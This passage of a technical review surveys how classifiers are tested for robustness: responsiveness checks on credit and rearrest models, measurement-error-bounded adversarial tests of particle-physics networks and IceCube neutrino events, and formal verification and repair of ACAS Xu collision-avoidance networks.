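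One classifier accounted for 81 of those 121. It was a linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a few cases at a time and, unlike an ensemble, does not average over many models. Oddly, the errors improved performance in most of the important combinations (91 per cent for shopping and 86 per cent for credit). Maurino suggests that outliers may make the rarer class easier to separate. The improvement may mostly reflect poor results on the clean data, because he left every classifier at its default settings. Most usefully for a credit tester, corrupting inputs of little importance could still destabilise the weak linear classifier, so a list of important inputs is not a safe guide to which ones to test.

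TabPFN, a newer rival to XGBoost, is a neural network trained in advance on a great many tables, and it makes predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two on 49 data sets, first clean and then under eight kinds of deliberate disturbance. TabPFN had the higher average score every time, by 0.026 on clean data and by 0.014 to 0.046 on disturbed data. But under five of the eight disturbances, TabPFN's score fell further from its clean level than XGBoost's did, so there is little sign that TabPFN is more stable, even though it is more accurate on these data.

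### Testing changes that a borrower could make

Random noise represents errors in the data, but borrowers also change their own records by paying off a debt or opening a savings account. A lender may want to know whether any such change would reverse a refusal. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) define the responsiveness of a prediction as the probability that a feasible change produces a chosen outcome, such as approval. The tester specifies which changes are feasible, since some inputs can only rise, some cannot change, and some must change together. The procedure then draws random changes that obey these rules, runs the model on each, and counts how many produce the chosen outcome.

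Their statistical guarantee is simple when there are no successes. To conclude that responsiveness is below τ, with a probability of at most α of being wrong, the tester needs n draws, where

n > ln α / ln(1 − τ)

For τ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the procedure requires 29 draws. Cheon and colleagues checked it on an XGBoost model of the German credit data, where they could find the true answer by trying every feasible change. With 30 draws, the procedure detected 88 per cent of the unresponsive predictions and raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of cases.

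By the same formula, if none of Wells Fargo's 100 perturbations per customer moves a prediction by more than a chosen limit, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of such perturbations would. A jump that 1 per cent of perturbations trigger has a 37 per cent chance of being missed by all 100, and a tester would need 299 perturbations to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

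The rules about which changes are feasible matter as much as the number of draws. In a test of models that detect automated social-media accounts, Cheon and colleagues found that one model appeared impossible to game under a simplified version of the rules, but 57 per cent of its predictions could be gamed under the full rules. The correlated noise in the Wells Fargo method serves a similar purpose to these rules, but it only makes impossible records less likely, whereas explicit rules exclude them.

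The procedure also finds undersensitivity, which ArPPV would score favourably as stability. Cheon and colleagues trained models to predict rearrest from the records of 29,400 people released in New York State. For 17.3 per cent of those predicted to be rearrested, practically no feasible change would alter the prediction, not even clearing their criminal history. To find the cause, the researchers relaxed the rules on feasible changes one at a time. The largest effects came from age at release and a record of drug abuse, neither of which the person could change.

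A test of this kind covers only the people in the data set. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) presents a method for checking a whole region of the input space. The method either finds areas where everyone would receive a fixed prediction or certifies that the region contains none, so a lender can learn about applicants unlike any it has seen.

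## Particle-physics classifiers: perturbations no larger than the measurement error

Particle physicists have a better basis for a perturbation budget than the round 5 per cent used in the Wells Fargo test, because they know roughly how precisely their detectors measure each quantity. If a detector measures momentum to within 2 per cent, a classifier's output shouldn't change much when the momentum changes by 2 per cent. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) built a worst-case test on this idea to find out whether realistic detector errors would change the classification, and whether the usual checks would reveal it.

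Particle-physics classifiers sort events, records of single particle collisions, into signal (the process under study) and background. Physicists train them on simulated events, because only a simulation supplies the true label, and then apply them to real ones. Where the simulation is slightly wrong, a network may learn patterns that real events don't have. The main safeguard is to compare the distribution of each input, and the correlations between pairs of inputs, in simulated and real events from a control region, a part of the data that contains little signal. These checks can miss errors in how three or more inputs vary together, which can affect a network because it combines many inputs at once.

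### Three simulated tasks

Flek and colleagues simulated proton collisions like those at CERN's accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, and trained a network for each of three tasks.

The smallest network has about 7,000 weights and separates events with a pair of top quarks from events with a pair of W bosons. Both kinds of event can produce an electron or muon and several jets (sprays of particles that start from a single quark or gluon), but top quarks usually produce more jets with higher momentum. Its 12 inputs include the directions of the two leading jets and their transverse momentum, the momentum at right angles to the beam.

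A network with about 100,000 weights classifies jets by whether they started from a quark or a gluon. Gluon jets tend to be broader and contain more particles, so the inputs describe up to 50 particle tracks in each jet.

The third network, a transformer with about 400,000 weights, classifies events by whether their missing transverse energy exceeds 60 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit physicists use for both energy and momentum. Neutrinos leave no trace in the detector, so physicists can infer their presence only from an imbalance in the momentum of everything else.

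Each task also has a simple rule for comparison. The top-quark rule requires more than two jets, with transverse momentum above 60 GeV in the leading jet and above 40 GeV in the next.

### Searching within the measurement error

The search starts with a trained network and an event with a known true label. The researchers assume that each input xᵢ has a standard error σᵢ = fᵢ · |xᵢ|. In the first two tasks, the fraction fᵢ is 2 per cent for transverse momentum, 0.1 per cent for angles and 0.5 per cent for the distance by which a track misses the collision point. The search can change each input by at most three standard errors. For a jet with a transverse momentum of 100 GeV, the standard error is 2 GeV, so the search can change that momentum to any value between 94 and 106 GeV.

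Within these limits, the search looks for the altered event x′ with the highest value of

loss(x′) − 0.5 · D − 0.5 · mean(zᵢ²), where zᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) / σᵢ

Training normally reduces the loss, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the true label. D measures visible changes to the data. The researchers calculate it by sorting each input's values into bins and comparing the altered counts with the original ones, so any change that would show up in a plot of that input lowers the objective. The last term penalises large errors, which are rarer in practice than small ones.

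The method is projected gradient ascent. At each step, the program computes the slope of the objective with respect to every input and uses only its sign, which shows whether raising or lowering that input does more harm. It then moves each input a small distance in that direction. The program multiplies each move by e^(−z²/2), where z is the input's distance from its measured value in standard errors. This factor is 1 at the start, 0.61 at one standard error and 0.01 at three. If an input still passes its limit, the program returns it to the limit, which is the "projection". The program repeats this 20 times for the first two tasks and 15 times for the third.

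Flek and colleagues also intended the last penalty to prevent one-sided shifts, since real measurement errors go both ways. As defined, the penalty doesn't do this on its own, because the mean of z² is 1 whether every jet gains one standard error or half gain one and half lose one. D must be the main limit on one-sided shifts, because raising every jet's momentum would move the whole distribution.

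### Whether a second classifier can tell

The altered events looked normal in the usual comparisons. The distribution of each input stayed within its statistical uncertainty, and the correlations between inputs hardly changed. The researchers then trained a second network, with the same design as the first, to distinguish original top-quark events from their altered versions. Its AUC was 0.495, with a standard error of 0.002; random guessing gives 0.5. Results were similar for the other tasks.

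This check is stricter than looking at plots, but the altered events still can't have the same distribution as the originals. A fixed network's AUC depends only on the distribution of its scores within each class, so the first network's AUC would not have fallen from 0.842 to 0.815 if the alterations had left both classes' distributions unchanged. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the two curves shifted toward each other by the same amount, the first network's score would separate altered from original events within each class with an AUC of about 0.52, a weak signal that the second network did not detect.

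A physicist could look for the shift directly by comparing the first network's scores on real and simulated events. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a normal check in validation regions, but notes that the simulation may be wrong in a different way in the region where physicists use the classifier.

### How much performance the networks lost

The alterations changed the labels of 2 to 3 per cent of events. The table shows their effect on performance. "Signal found" is the share of signal events that a network or rule accepts. Each network is set to reject as much background as the simple rule for its task.

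| Task | Network's AUC, original → altered | Signal found by network | Signal found by simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks or W bosons | 0.842 → 0.815 | 60.0% → 58.0% | 39.4% → 39.4% |
| Quark or gluon jet | 0.704 → 0.692 | 79.4% → 78.1% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Missing transverse energy | 0.668 → 0.658 | 49.0% → 48.0% | 40.5% → 40.1% |

The events that changed label were mostly near the decision threshold, as expected from such small alterations. The losses are still large enough to matter in a precise measurement. If a physicist estimates the number of top-quark events by dividing the number accepted by an assumed efficiency of 60 per cent, but the true efficiency is 58 per cent, the estimate is about 3 per cent too low. Flek and colleagues leave the effect on complete measurements to later work.

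The top-quark rule's results didn't change at all when the events were altered, but the rule misses a third of the signal that the network finds. Even on altered events, the network finds 58 per cent of the signal and the rule finds 39 per cent, so stability isn't a good reason to choose the rule. The quark–gluon rule is even worse, barely better than chance, since it accepts 57 per cent of the signal and rejects only 49 per cent of the background.

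The comparison also favours the rules, because the researchers aimed the alterations at the networks. A leading jet of 61 GeV passes the 60 GeV threshold, but an error of one standard deviation in the wrong direction would make it fail. A search aimed at the rule could change its decision on many such events, but no one has run that search. In the quark–gluon task, even with alterations aimed at the network, the rule lost 0.8 points of signal and 0.7 points of background rejection, not far from the network's loss of 1.3 points of signal.

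The smallest network's score fell most, which Flek and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a few dominant inputs. The larger networks' decisions depend on many tracks, so an error in one track matters less. This explanation is plausible, but the three networks also differ in task, training data and assumed errors. The smallest network also started furthest above the 0.5 that guessing would score. It lost 8 per cent of that margin, and the other two lost about 6 per cent of theirs, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

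An earlier experiment with two networks on the same task gives some evidence the other way. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, trained one network on four quantities that physicists had designed and another on about 200 raw values. Under the more realistic of their two attacks, which altered signal and background alike, the first network's expected power to detect a signal was off by about 15 per cent and the second's by about 25 per cent. However, this attack had to leave the mass of background jets nearly unchanged, which may have protected the first network because it depended heavily on mass. The other attack altered only signal events, without that restriction, and put the expected power of both networks off by about 30 per cent. Settling the question would require training networks of several sizes on one task with the same inputs.

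Flek and colleagues repeated the top-quark test, this time searching for the smallest change that pushes an event past the threshold by a set margin. The AUC fell less than with the first search, to 0.822, but the share of signal found fell further, to 57.2 per cent. Neither search is certain to find the most damaging change permitted, so the worst-case drop in performance may be larger than either search found.

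### What the measurement-error limit adds

Earlier attacks by overlapping groups of researchers preserved the look of the data but allowed changes larger than the measurement error. The method in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) shuffles values within an input's distribution. This hardly changes the distribution, but it shrinks the correlations between the shuffled inputs towards zero, which a physicist could notice. Bechtle and colleagues added a penalty for changes in correlation. Their attack changed the classifier's label for 89 per cent of events in a search for the Higgs boson and about 68 per cent in a task with top-quark and W-boson jets.

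The drop from such figures to the 2 or 3 per cent that Flek and colleagues found is the best argument for a budget based on measurement error. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is too large for the difference in tasks to be the main reason. Most of the alterations that fooled the networks of Bechtle's group were probably larger than any plausible detector error. They were also easier to spot, and a network that the group trained to recognise altered Higgs events caught most of them. Only 5 to 8 per cent both changed the label and escaped detection.

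### Retraining on altered events

Flek and colleagues compared two repairs, retraining each network either on altered events alone or on original and altered events together. In the table, the first AUC in each cell is for original test events and the second for altered ones.

| Task | Trained on originals | Trained on altered only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks or W bosons | 0.842 / 0.815 | 0.824 / 0.834 | 0.840 / 0.846 |
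| Quark or gluon jet | 0.704 / 0.692 | 0.688 / 0.698 | 0.716 / 0.714 |
| Missing transverse energy | 0.668 / 0.658 | 0.657 / 0.648 | 0.660 / 0.666 |

Training only on altered events is a poor fix. It lowered the AUC on original events by 0.011 to 0.018, and the transformer still did worse on altered events than on originals. Training on both original and altered events removed the drop in all three tasks.

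The effect of mixed training on performance with original events varied. The top-quark network's performance barely fell, and the quark–gluon network's improved by 0.012. The quark–gluon task had the fewest examples, 50,000 jets, so the altered copies may have helped simply as extra data. Bechtle and colleagues gained about one percentage point in AUC when they added altered events to a deliberately small training set. After mixed training, however, the transformer found only 48.0 per cent of the signal among original events, the same share it had found among altered events before the repair. Its users would therefore lose roughly as much signal on ordinary data as the attack had removed in its worst case.

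The repair is probably also less effective than it looks. The researchers made the altered events once, using the original networks. A retrained network has a different decision boundary and therefore different weak points, which the old alterations may miss. A fair test would repeat the search for altered events on each retrained network.

In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) ran a fresh attack on each version of a network that uses 184 inputs to identify the type of quark behind a jet. They used a simple one-step attack, and in adversarial training they applied it to every batch of data using the network's current weights. When they attacked the finished networks, performance at telling charm-quark jets from lighter ones fell by about 21 per cent with ordinary training and by 8.2 per cent with adversarial training.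 On unaltered jets the two AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.759 and 0.757. Retraining therefore removes much of the weakness, but not all of it, with little loss of performance on unaltered jets.

Another reason to doubt that the gap has closed is that, after mixed training, two of the three networks in the table score slightly higher on altered events than on originals. The search uses the true label to choose which direction to push an event, so the alterations contain information about the label that a network can learn to exploit. Stein and colleagues looked for this effect, known as label leaking, in their own networks and did not find it. The differences in the table are only 0.006 and may be due to chance, but a fresh attack would remove the doubt.

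### The missing comparison with random noise

Flek and colleagues report no run with random errors of the same size, so it is hard to say whether the networks are sensitive to measurement error in general or only to particular combinations of errors that push the output toward a wrong answer.

The second is more likely, for the same geometric reason that random changes rarely fooled Sutton and colleagues' photograph classifiers. If a network's score depends equally on n inputs, errors that all point in the harmful direction have √n times the typical effect of random ones, which is about 3.5 times for 12 inputs and 17 times for 300. Random errors also help as often as they harm, so many of the events they push across the threshold will be labelled correctly. The simulation also includes some measurement error, so ordinary training has already exposed the networks to such noise.

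If random noise lowered the top-quark network's AUC by nearly 0.027, physicists should expect that loss routinely in real data. If noise barely changed the AUC, a loss that large would require the measurement errors to combine in an unusual way. Comparing random noise with the attack would take little computation, since random noise needs no search, and Nachman and Shimmin had already plotted random changes beside their attacks in 2019.

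### MiniFool and the seven neutrinos

The idea of scaling an attack by measurement error comes from an earlier method by several of the same researchers. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, alter one event at a time by minimising

(1/N) · Σᵢ ((x′ᵢ − xᵢ) / (s · σᵢ))² + (f(x′) − g)²

The first part of the sum is the average squared change across the N inputs, in units of the measurement error. The second part is the squared distance between the network's score f and a target g, usually 0 for an event that the network had scored near 1. Changing the score can reduce the sum by at most 1, and moving every input by one standard error adds 1 when s = 1. The minimum therefore lies at a changed classification only if fairly small errors can produce that change. The tester can raise s to see how much larger the errors would have to be.

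The researchers developed MiniFool for IceCube, a neutrino observatory with 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. In 2024 IceCube reported seven events that looked like tau neutrinos, which are hard to distinguish from electron neutrinos. It had expected about 0.5 such events from background. A neural network had helped to select the seven. The researchers ran the MiniFool attack on all of them, assuming an error of 10 per cent in the light recorded in each pixel of an event's image, which is roughly the experimental uncertainty.

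One event changed classification at s = 1, and even at somewhat smaller values. The other six kept theirs until s reached about 10, where the errors would be as large as the signal itself. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed classification at s = 1 or below, while genuine tau neutrinos needed much larger errors. The event that changed at s = 1 may therefore be background. That would not be surprising, because an expected background of 0.5 events gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

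This is a different and perhaps more valuable use of a sensitivity test. The true labels of the seven events are unknown, so accuracy can't be measured, but the test still shows which of them deserves a second look. Wrong classifications were also easier to overturn than right ones with handwritten digits and jets from bottom quarks.

The bottom-quark test used DeepJet, a network with more than 600 inputs. The researchers didn't have measurement errors for these inputs, so they set every σᵢ to 1 on a normalised scale. The AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at s = 0.0003. Without measured errors, no one can say whether a perturbation of this size corresponds to an error the detector could make, and the researchers call the exercise a simple stress test.

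MiniFool can also take a few seconds per event, which makes it slow for large samples. Because it treats each event separately, it may push the same input in the same direction throughout a sample and visibly distort that input's distribution. The 2026 method added its penalty D to prevent this.

### An envelope under assumed errors

Flek and colleagues describe their result as an envelope within an assumed model of the errors, and say that it doesn't imply an actual bias in nature. The 2 to 3 per cent of flipped events is thus an estimate of how many classifications could change if the errors combined in the worst way for the network, rather than how often real detector errors change them.

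No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared yet, but *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (Stein, 2023) had already made the main objection to tests of this kind. The differences between nature and a simulation arise independently of the network, so it is unrealistic to expect them to point in exactly the most harmful direction. Nachman and Shimmin accept this and conclude that physicists can reasonably ignore errors of that kind if a network withstands the attack, but that a failure gives only an upper limit on the harm, which may be far too high. A network may also pass the test only because the search for harmful perturbations was weak.

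In other respects the envelope is too narrow. The perturbations can change a track's momentum but can't add, remove or split tracks, and the theory of how quarks turn into jets is uncertain in these ways. Stein notes that adversarial methods can hardly deal with errors in that theory.

Some of the assumed errors are also doubtful. For the transformer, Flek and colleagues allowed errors of 4 per cent on one component of transverse momentum and 0.1 per cent on the perpendicular component, to avoid artificially distorting the momentum balance. But a detector that is symmetric around the beam should not measure one component so much better than the other. Making an angle's error proportional to the angle is odd too, because a jet at angle zero then has no error, even though the zero direction is arbitrary. A physicist who wants to use the envelope as an uncertainty should replace these figures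 with measured errors, including the correlations between them.

Evidence from real collisions is limited and somewhat mixed. Bechtle and colleagues applied a network that recognises altered events to 2012 data from CMS, one of the collider's main detectors. It accepted about as many real events as simulated ones, so real events don't generally resemble the altered ones. *A modern framework for jet tagger development* (2023) compares two versions of a jet classifier on 2017 CMS data, one trained normally and the other adversarially, with attacks on its inputs. The adversarially trained version's scores agreed much better between real and simulated events. This was a proof of concept on one selection of data, but it suggests that resistance to artificial worst cases also helps against the errors that simulations actually contain.

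CMS now uses adversarial training in its working classifiers. *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (CMS, 2025) compares several generations of them on simulated top-quark events. With 1 per cent of other jets wrongly accepted, the first adversarially trained version found 81.7 per cent of bottom-quark jets, slightly fewer than the 82.8 per cent found by the older DeepJet. The latest version found 85.9 per cent. It is also a larger network trained on twice as much data as its immediate predecessor, so the figures don't isolate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, but they show that CMS could adopt it without losing accuracy overall.

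## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving stability and covering the gaps

Flek and colleagues could not be sure that their search had found the most damaging perturbation within the budget. A verifier is a program that can settle this by trying either to prove that no input within a stated range changes the model's decision or to find one that does. This approach is called formal verification. A standard test case for it is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, along with the experimental neural networks that researchers built to replace the system's large lookup table.

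### A table compressed into 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table and their first attempt to replace it. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million input combinations, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

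The 600 million scores take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. That is too much for certified avionics, for which Julian and colleagues thought less than 120 megabytes would be acceptable. Their network needed 2.4 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of states.

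The best two scores are often close, so a small error in a score can change the advisory. A network trained to minimise ordinary squared error reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The researchers then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, which raised the figure to 90 to 94 per cent. In simulated encounters, their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The researchers attribute this to the network's scores changing smoothly, whereas the table's jump from one grid point to the next.

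A later version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 hidden units in six layers. The units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the first detailed attempt to verify these networks, reports that together they need less than 3 megabytes.

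### Turning a stability claim into constraints

To check a claim such as "no input in this box changes the advisory", a verifier looks for an exception. In these networks the lowest score is the best. Suppose that a network advises weak left at an input x, and that each of the five inputs may change by up to δ. An exception is an input x′ that satisfies three groups of constraints at once:

- xⱼ − δ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + δ, for every input j
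- z = a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and y = max(0, z), for every ReLU
- the score of some other advisory ≤ the score of weak left

If the constraints contradict one another, the verifier has proved the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. If they have a solution, that solution is a counterexample, which a tester can confirm by running it through the network. If the verifier reaches its time limit first, the claim is neither proved nor disproved, and the tester has to treat the box as unverified.

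The ReLUs make stability hard to prove. Each has two linear pieces, y = z when z is positive and y = 0 when it is negative, so 300 of them allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds, and split a ReLU into its two cases only where the bounds are too loose.

A network with one input and two ReLUs shows how this works. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x), for x between 0.9 and 1.1

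The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both x − 1 and 1 − x lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.1, and their sum lies between 0 and 0.2. This bound is valid but too wide, because the two ReLUs can't both output 0.1 for the same x. For example, it isn't tight enough to prove that the network's output stays below 0.15.

Splitting at x = 1 gives the true range. If x is at least 1, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x − 1. If x is at most 1, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is 1 − x. The output lies between 0 and 0.1 in both cases, so the claim holds. A claim that the output stays below 0.05 would be false, because x = 1.08 gives an output of 0.08.

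Linear bounds get there without splitting. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, a ReLU's output never exceeds (z + 0.1)/2, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

(x − 1 + 0.1)/2 + (1 − x + 0.1)/2 = 0.1

The x cancels, which it could not do under interval arithmetic, which discarded the link between the two ReLUs. Larger networks usually need both techniques.

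### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. It starts from values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and corrects the violations one by one, splitting a ReLU only if five corrections fail to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

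They tested local stability at five arbitrary points in one network, with values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Point | Largest δ proved stable | Smallest δ with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | none up to 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | none up to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.1 | none up to 0.1 |

Proof time rose steeply with the size of the box. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. The same δ applies to a distance, two angles and two speeds, so a tester would have to convert it into feet, degrees and feet per second to see whether it covers the sensors' errors.

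Five points are a tiny sample, and a counterexample near one of them isn't necessarily a fault. Any system that issues more than one advisory must switch between them somewhere, and every point close enough to a switch fails the test, so no useful network can be stable everywhere. For example, if each input runs from 0 to 1 and the advisory changes only when one of them crosses 0.5, a tenth of the input space lies within 0.05 of the switch.

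Katz and colleagues also checked ten properties specifying what the advisory should be across a whole region of inputs. For example, under stated conditions, the network must not report clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another property was that clear of conflict should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This failed on 35 networks. The verifier could not determine whether the failure was acceptable in flight, but the researchers judged that it was, because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

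### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools had converged on computing linear bounds on graphics processors, with case splitting where necessary. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026.

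The ten ACAS Xu properties make 186 problems, because four of them apply to all 45 networks. In 2026 three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 47, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2017 Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property on 41 networks, and timed out on the other four. Case splitting still matters, since a deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without it proved only 54 of the 139 true claims.

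The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the 2026 problem sets.

| Problem set | Weights per network | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

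A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are small but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, while some problems for the large VGGNet16 let only one pixel change. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, left out problems that basic linear bounds could prove, so the share of problems solved is not a reliable estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary inputs. For networks that these tools can't verify, randomised smoothing can give a probabilistic guarantee.

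Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

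A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result deserves suspicion because ACT came tenth overall and had ten incorrect answers elsewhere. ACT may have been right, but the set's designers had removed problems for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to supply a proof, called a certificate, that another program can check. In the small example above, suppose that x is at least 1 and the output is at least 0.15. Then x must be at least 1.15, but the box requires x to be at most 1.1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.05, which is impossible. For a larger network, the certificate is a long list of such combinations, at least one for each case, and checking them is much easier than finding them. Desmartin, Isac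 and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

### From single points to clusters

Proofs around individual points leave most of the input space uncovered. *DeepSafe* (2017) uses data to choose larger regions that are likely to be safe. It groups similar inputs, splitting any group with mixed labels until each contains only one label. The verifier then finds a radius around each group's centre within which the network always gives that label. Because each region is based on many inputs, it should be larger than a box around an arbitrary point.

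The method assumes that the true label is the same throughout the region. For ACAS Xu, developers can check this against the lookup table. In applications without such a table, a rare exception may lie between the data points. Proving that the network gives the same label throughout the region would then show that it is undersensitive, because its output should change at the exception.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe how to apply these methods to a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. The work belongs to SafeSCAD, a project on cars that share control with a driver. Such a car needs to know how quickly the driver could take over. The researchers distinguish several checks:

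- Local robustness is the smallest change, applied to all inputs together, that alters the prediction.
- Targeted robustness is the smallest change that produces one particular wrong prediction.
- Sensitivity is the smallest change in a single input that alters the prediction. A tester can measure it separately for increases and decreases, which may reveal a bias.

Targeted robustness is useful when some errors are worse than others. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of proving that no small change makes the network label a fast driver as slow. Labeling a slow driver as fast seems more dangerous, since the car might hand over control too late, and the same check can rule that out. For ACAS Xu, a tester could tolerate a switch from weak left to strong left but not one from strong left to strong right.

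Testing one input at a time helps identify which measurement to improve, but it can miss harmful combinations of changes. The smallest harmful change is never larger when all inputs can vary than when only one can, and it may be much smaller.

### Retraining and repair

A counterexample gives developers a specific case to correct. One ACAS Xu property requires the network to either repeat weak left or report clear of conflict when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove this discrepancy. Grese and Pasareanu also recommend generating more examples from each counterexample and adding them to the training data.

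Retraining may not remove the fault, and it changes weights throughout the network, so the earlier proofs no longer apply. Repeating them is now a small burden for ACAS Xu, because all 186 checks take at most six hours, but it could be a serious one for large image classifiers.

A more controlled repair changes only the last layer. Let h(x) be the outputs of the final hidden layer. The scores are then

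s(x) = W · h(x) + b

If the earlier layers stay fixed, h(x) is a list of fixed numbers at each counterexample, so requiring the right advisory to have the lowest score by a chosen margin puts a linear constraint on W and b. A linear program can then find the smallest change to the 255 numbers in W and b that satisfies this constraint, if one exists.

The same method can correct an entire box of inputs if no ReLU switches between its two cases inside the box. The scores are then linear in x, so if the right advisory has the best score at every corner, it does everywhere in the box. A box with five input dimensions has 32 corners, and comparing the right advisory with the four others at each corner gives 128 constraints. But the last layer affects every prediction, so repairing one region can move a boundary in another, and the developers have to verify the other regions again.

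### Falling back on the table

A fallback design doesn't use the network in regions that remain unverified. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine the networks with part of the original lookup table. Before release, developers divide the input space into boxes and check whether the network's advisory agrees with the table's in each. In flight, a simple switch selects the network in the boxes that passed and the stored part of the table in the others. Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, describes this "safety net" in slides as a backup for places where the networks reproduce the table poorly.

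A timeout now increases memory use instead of reducing safety, because an undecided box goes to the table. The memory saved depends on how many boxes pass. At four bytes per score, the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues considered acceptable would hold about 5 per cent of the table, so the networks would have to cover roughly the other 95 per cent. Storing scores at half that precision, which had worked for a related system, would double the share that fits.

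The design also makes it easier to argue for certification, since the table is a conventional component whose behaviour engineers already understand. But the design relies on the table being correct, so any fault in the table remains, and the network can't improve on the table's advisories as Julian's network did in simulation.

A network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a series of yes-or-no questions whose repeated branches share the same memory. It compares this method with the networks and the original table on embedded computers. If such a diagram reproduces the table exactly and fits on the aircraft's computer, engineers would have no approximation to verify.

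### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the network and the inputs in the stated box, but the aircraft uses a larger system. ACAS Xu generates several weighted samples to represent uncertainty about the intruder's position, then chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted total score. A proof for one network often carries over to this step, because an advisory with the lowest score at every sample also has the lowest total if the weights are positive. The box must contain all the samples, which is another reason to base δ on the sensors' errors.

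It is much harder to show that following the advisories prevents a collision. Each turn changes the next set of inputs, so a verifier would also have to model how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. Some current tools, including CORA, can analyse a network together with the system it controls.

A subtler problem is that most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and reset the calculation when it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct result.

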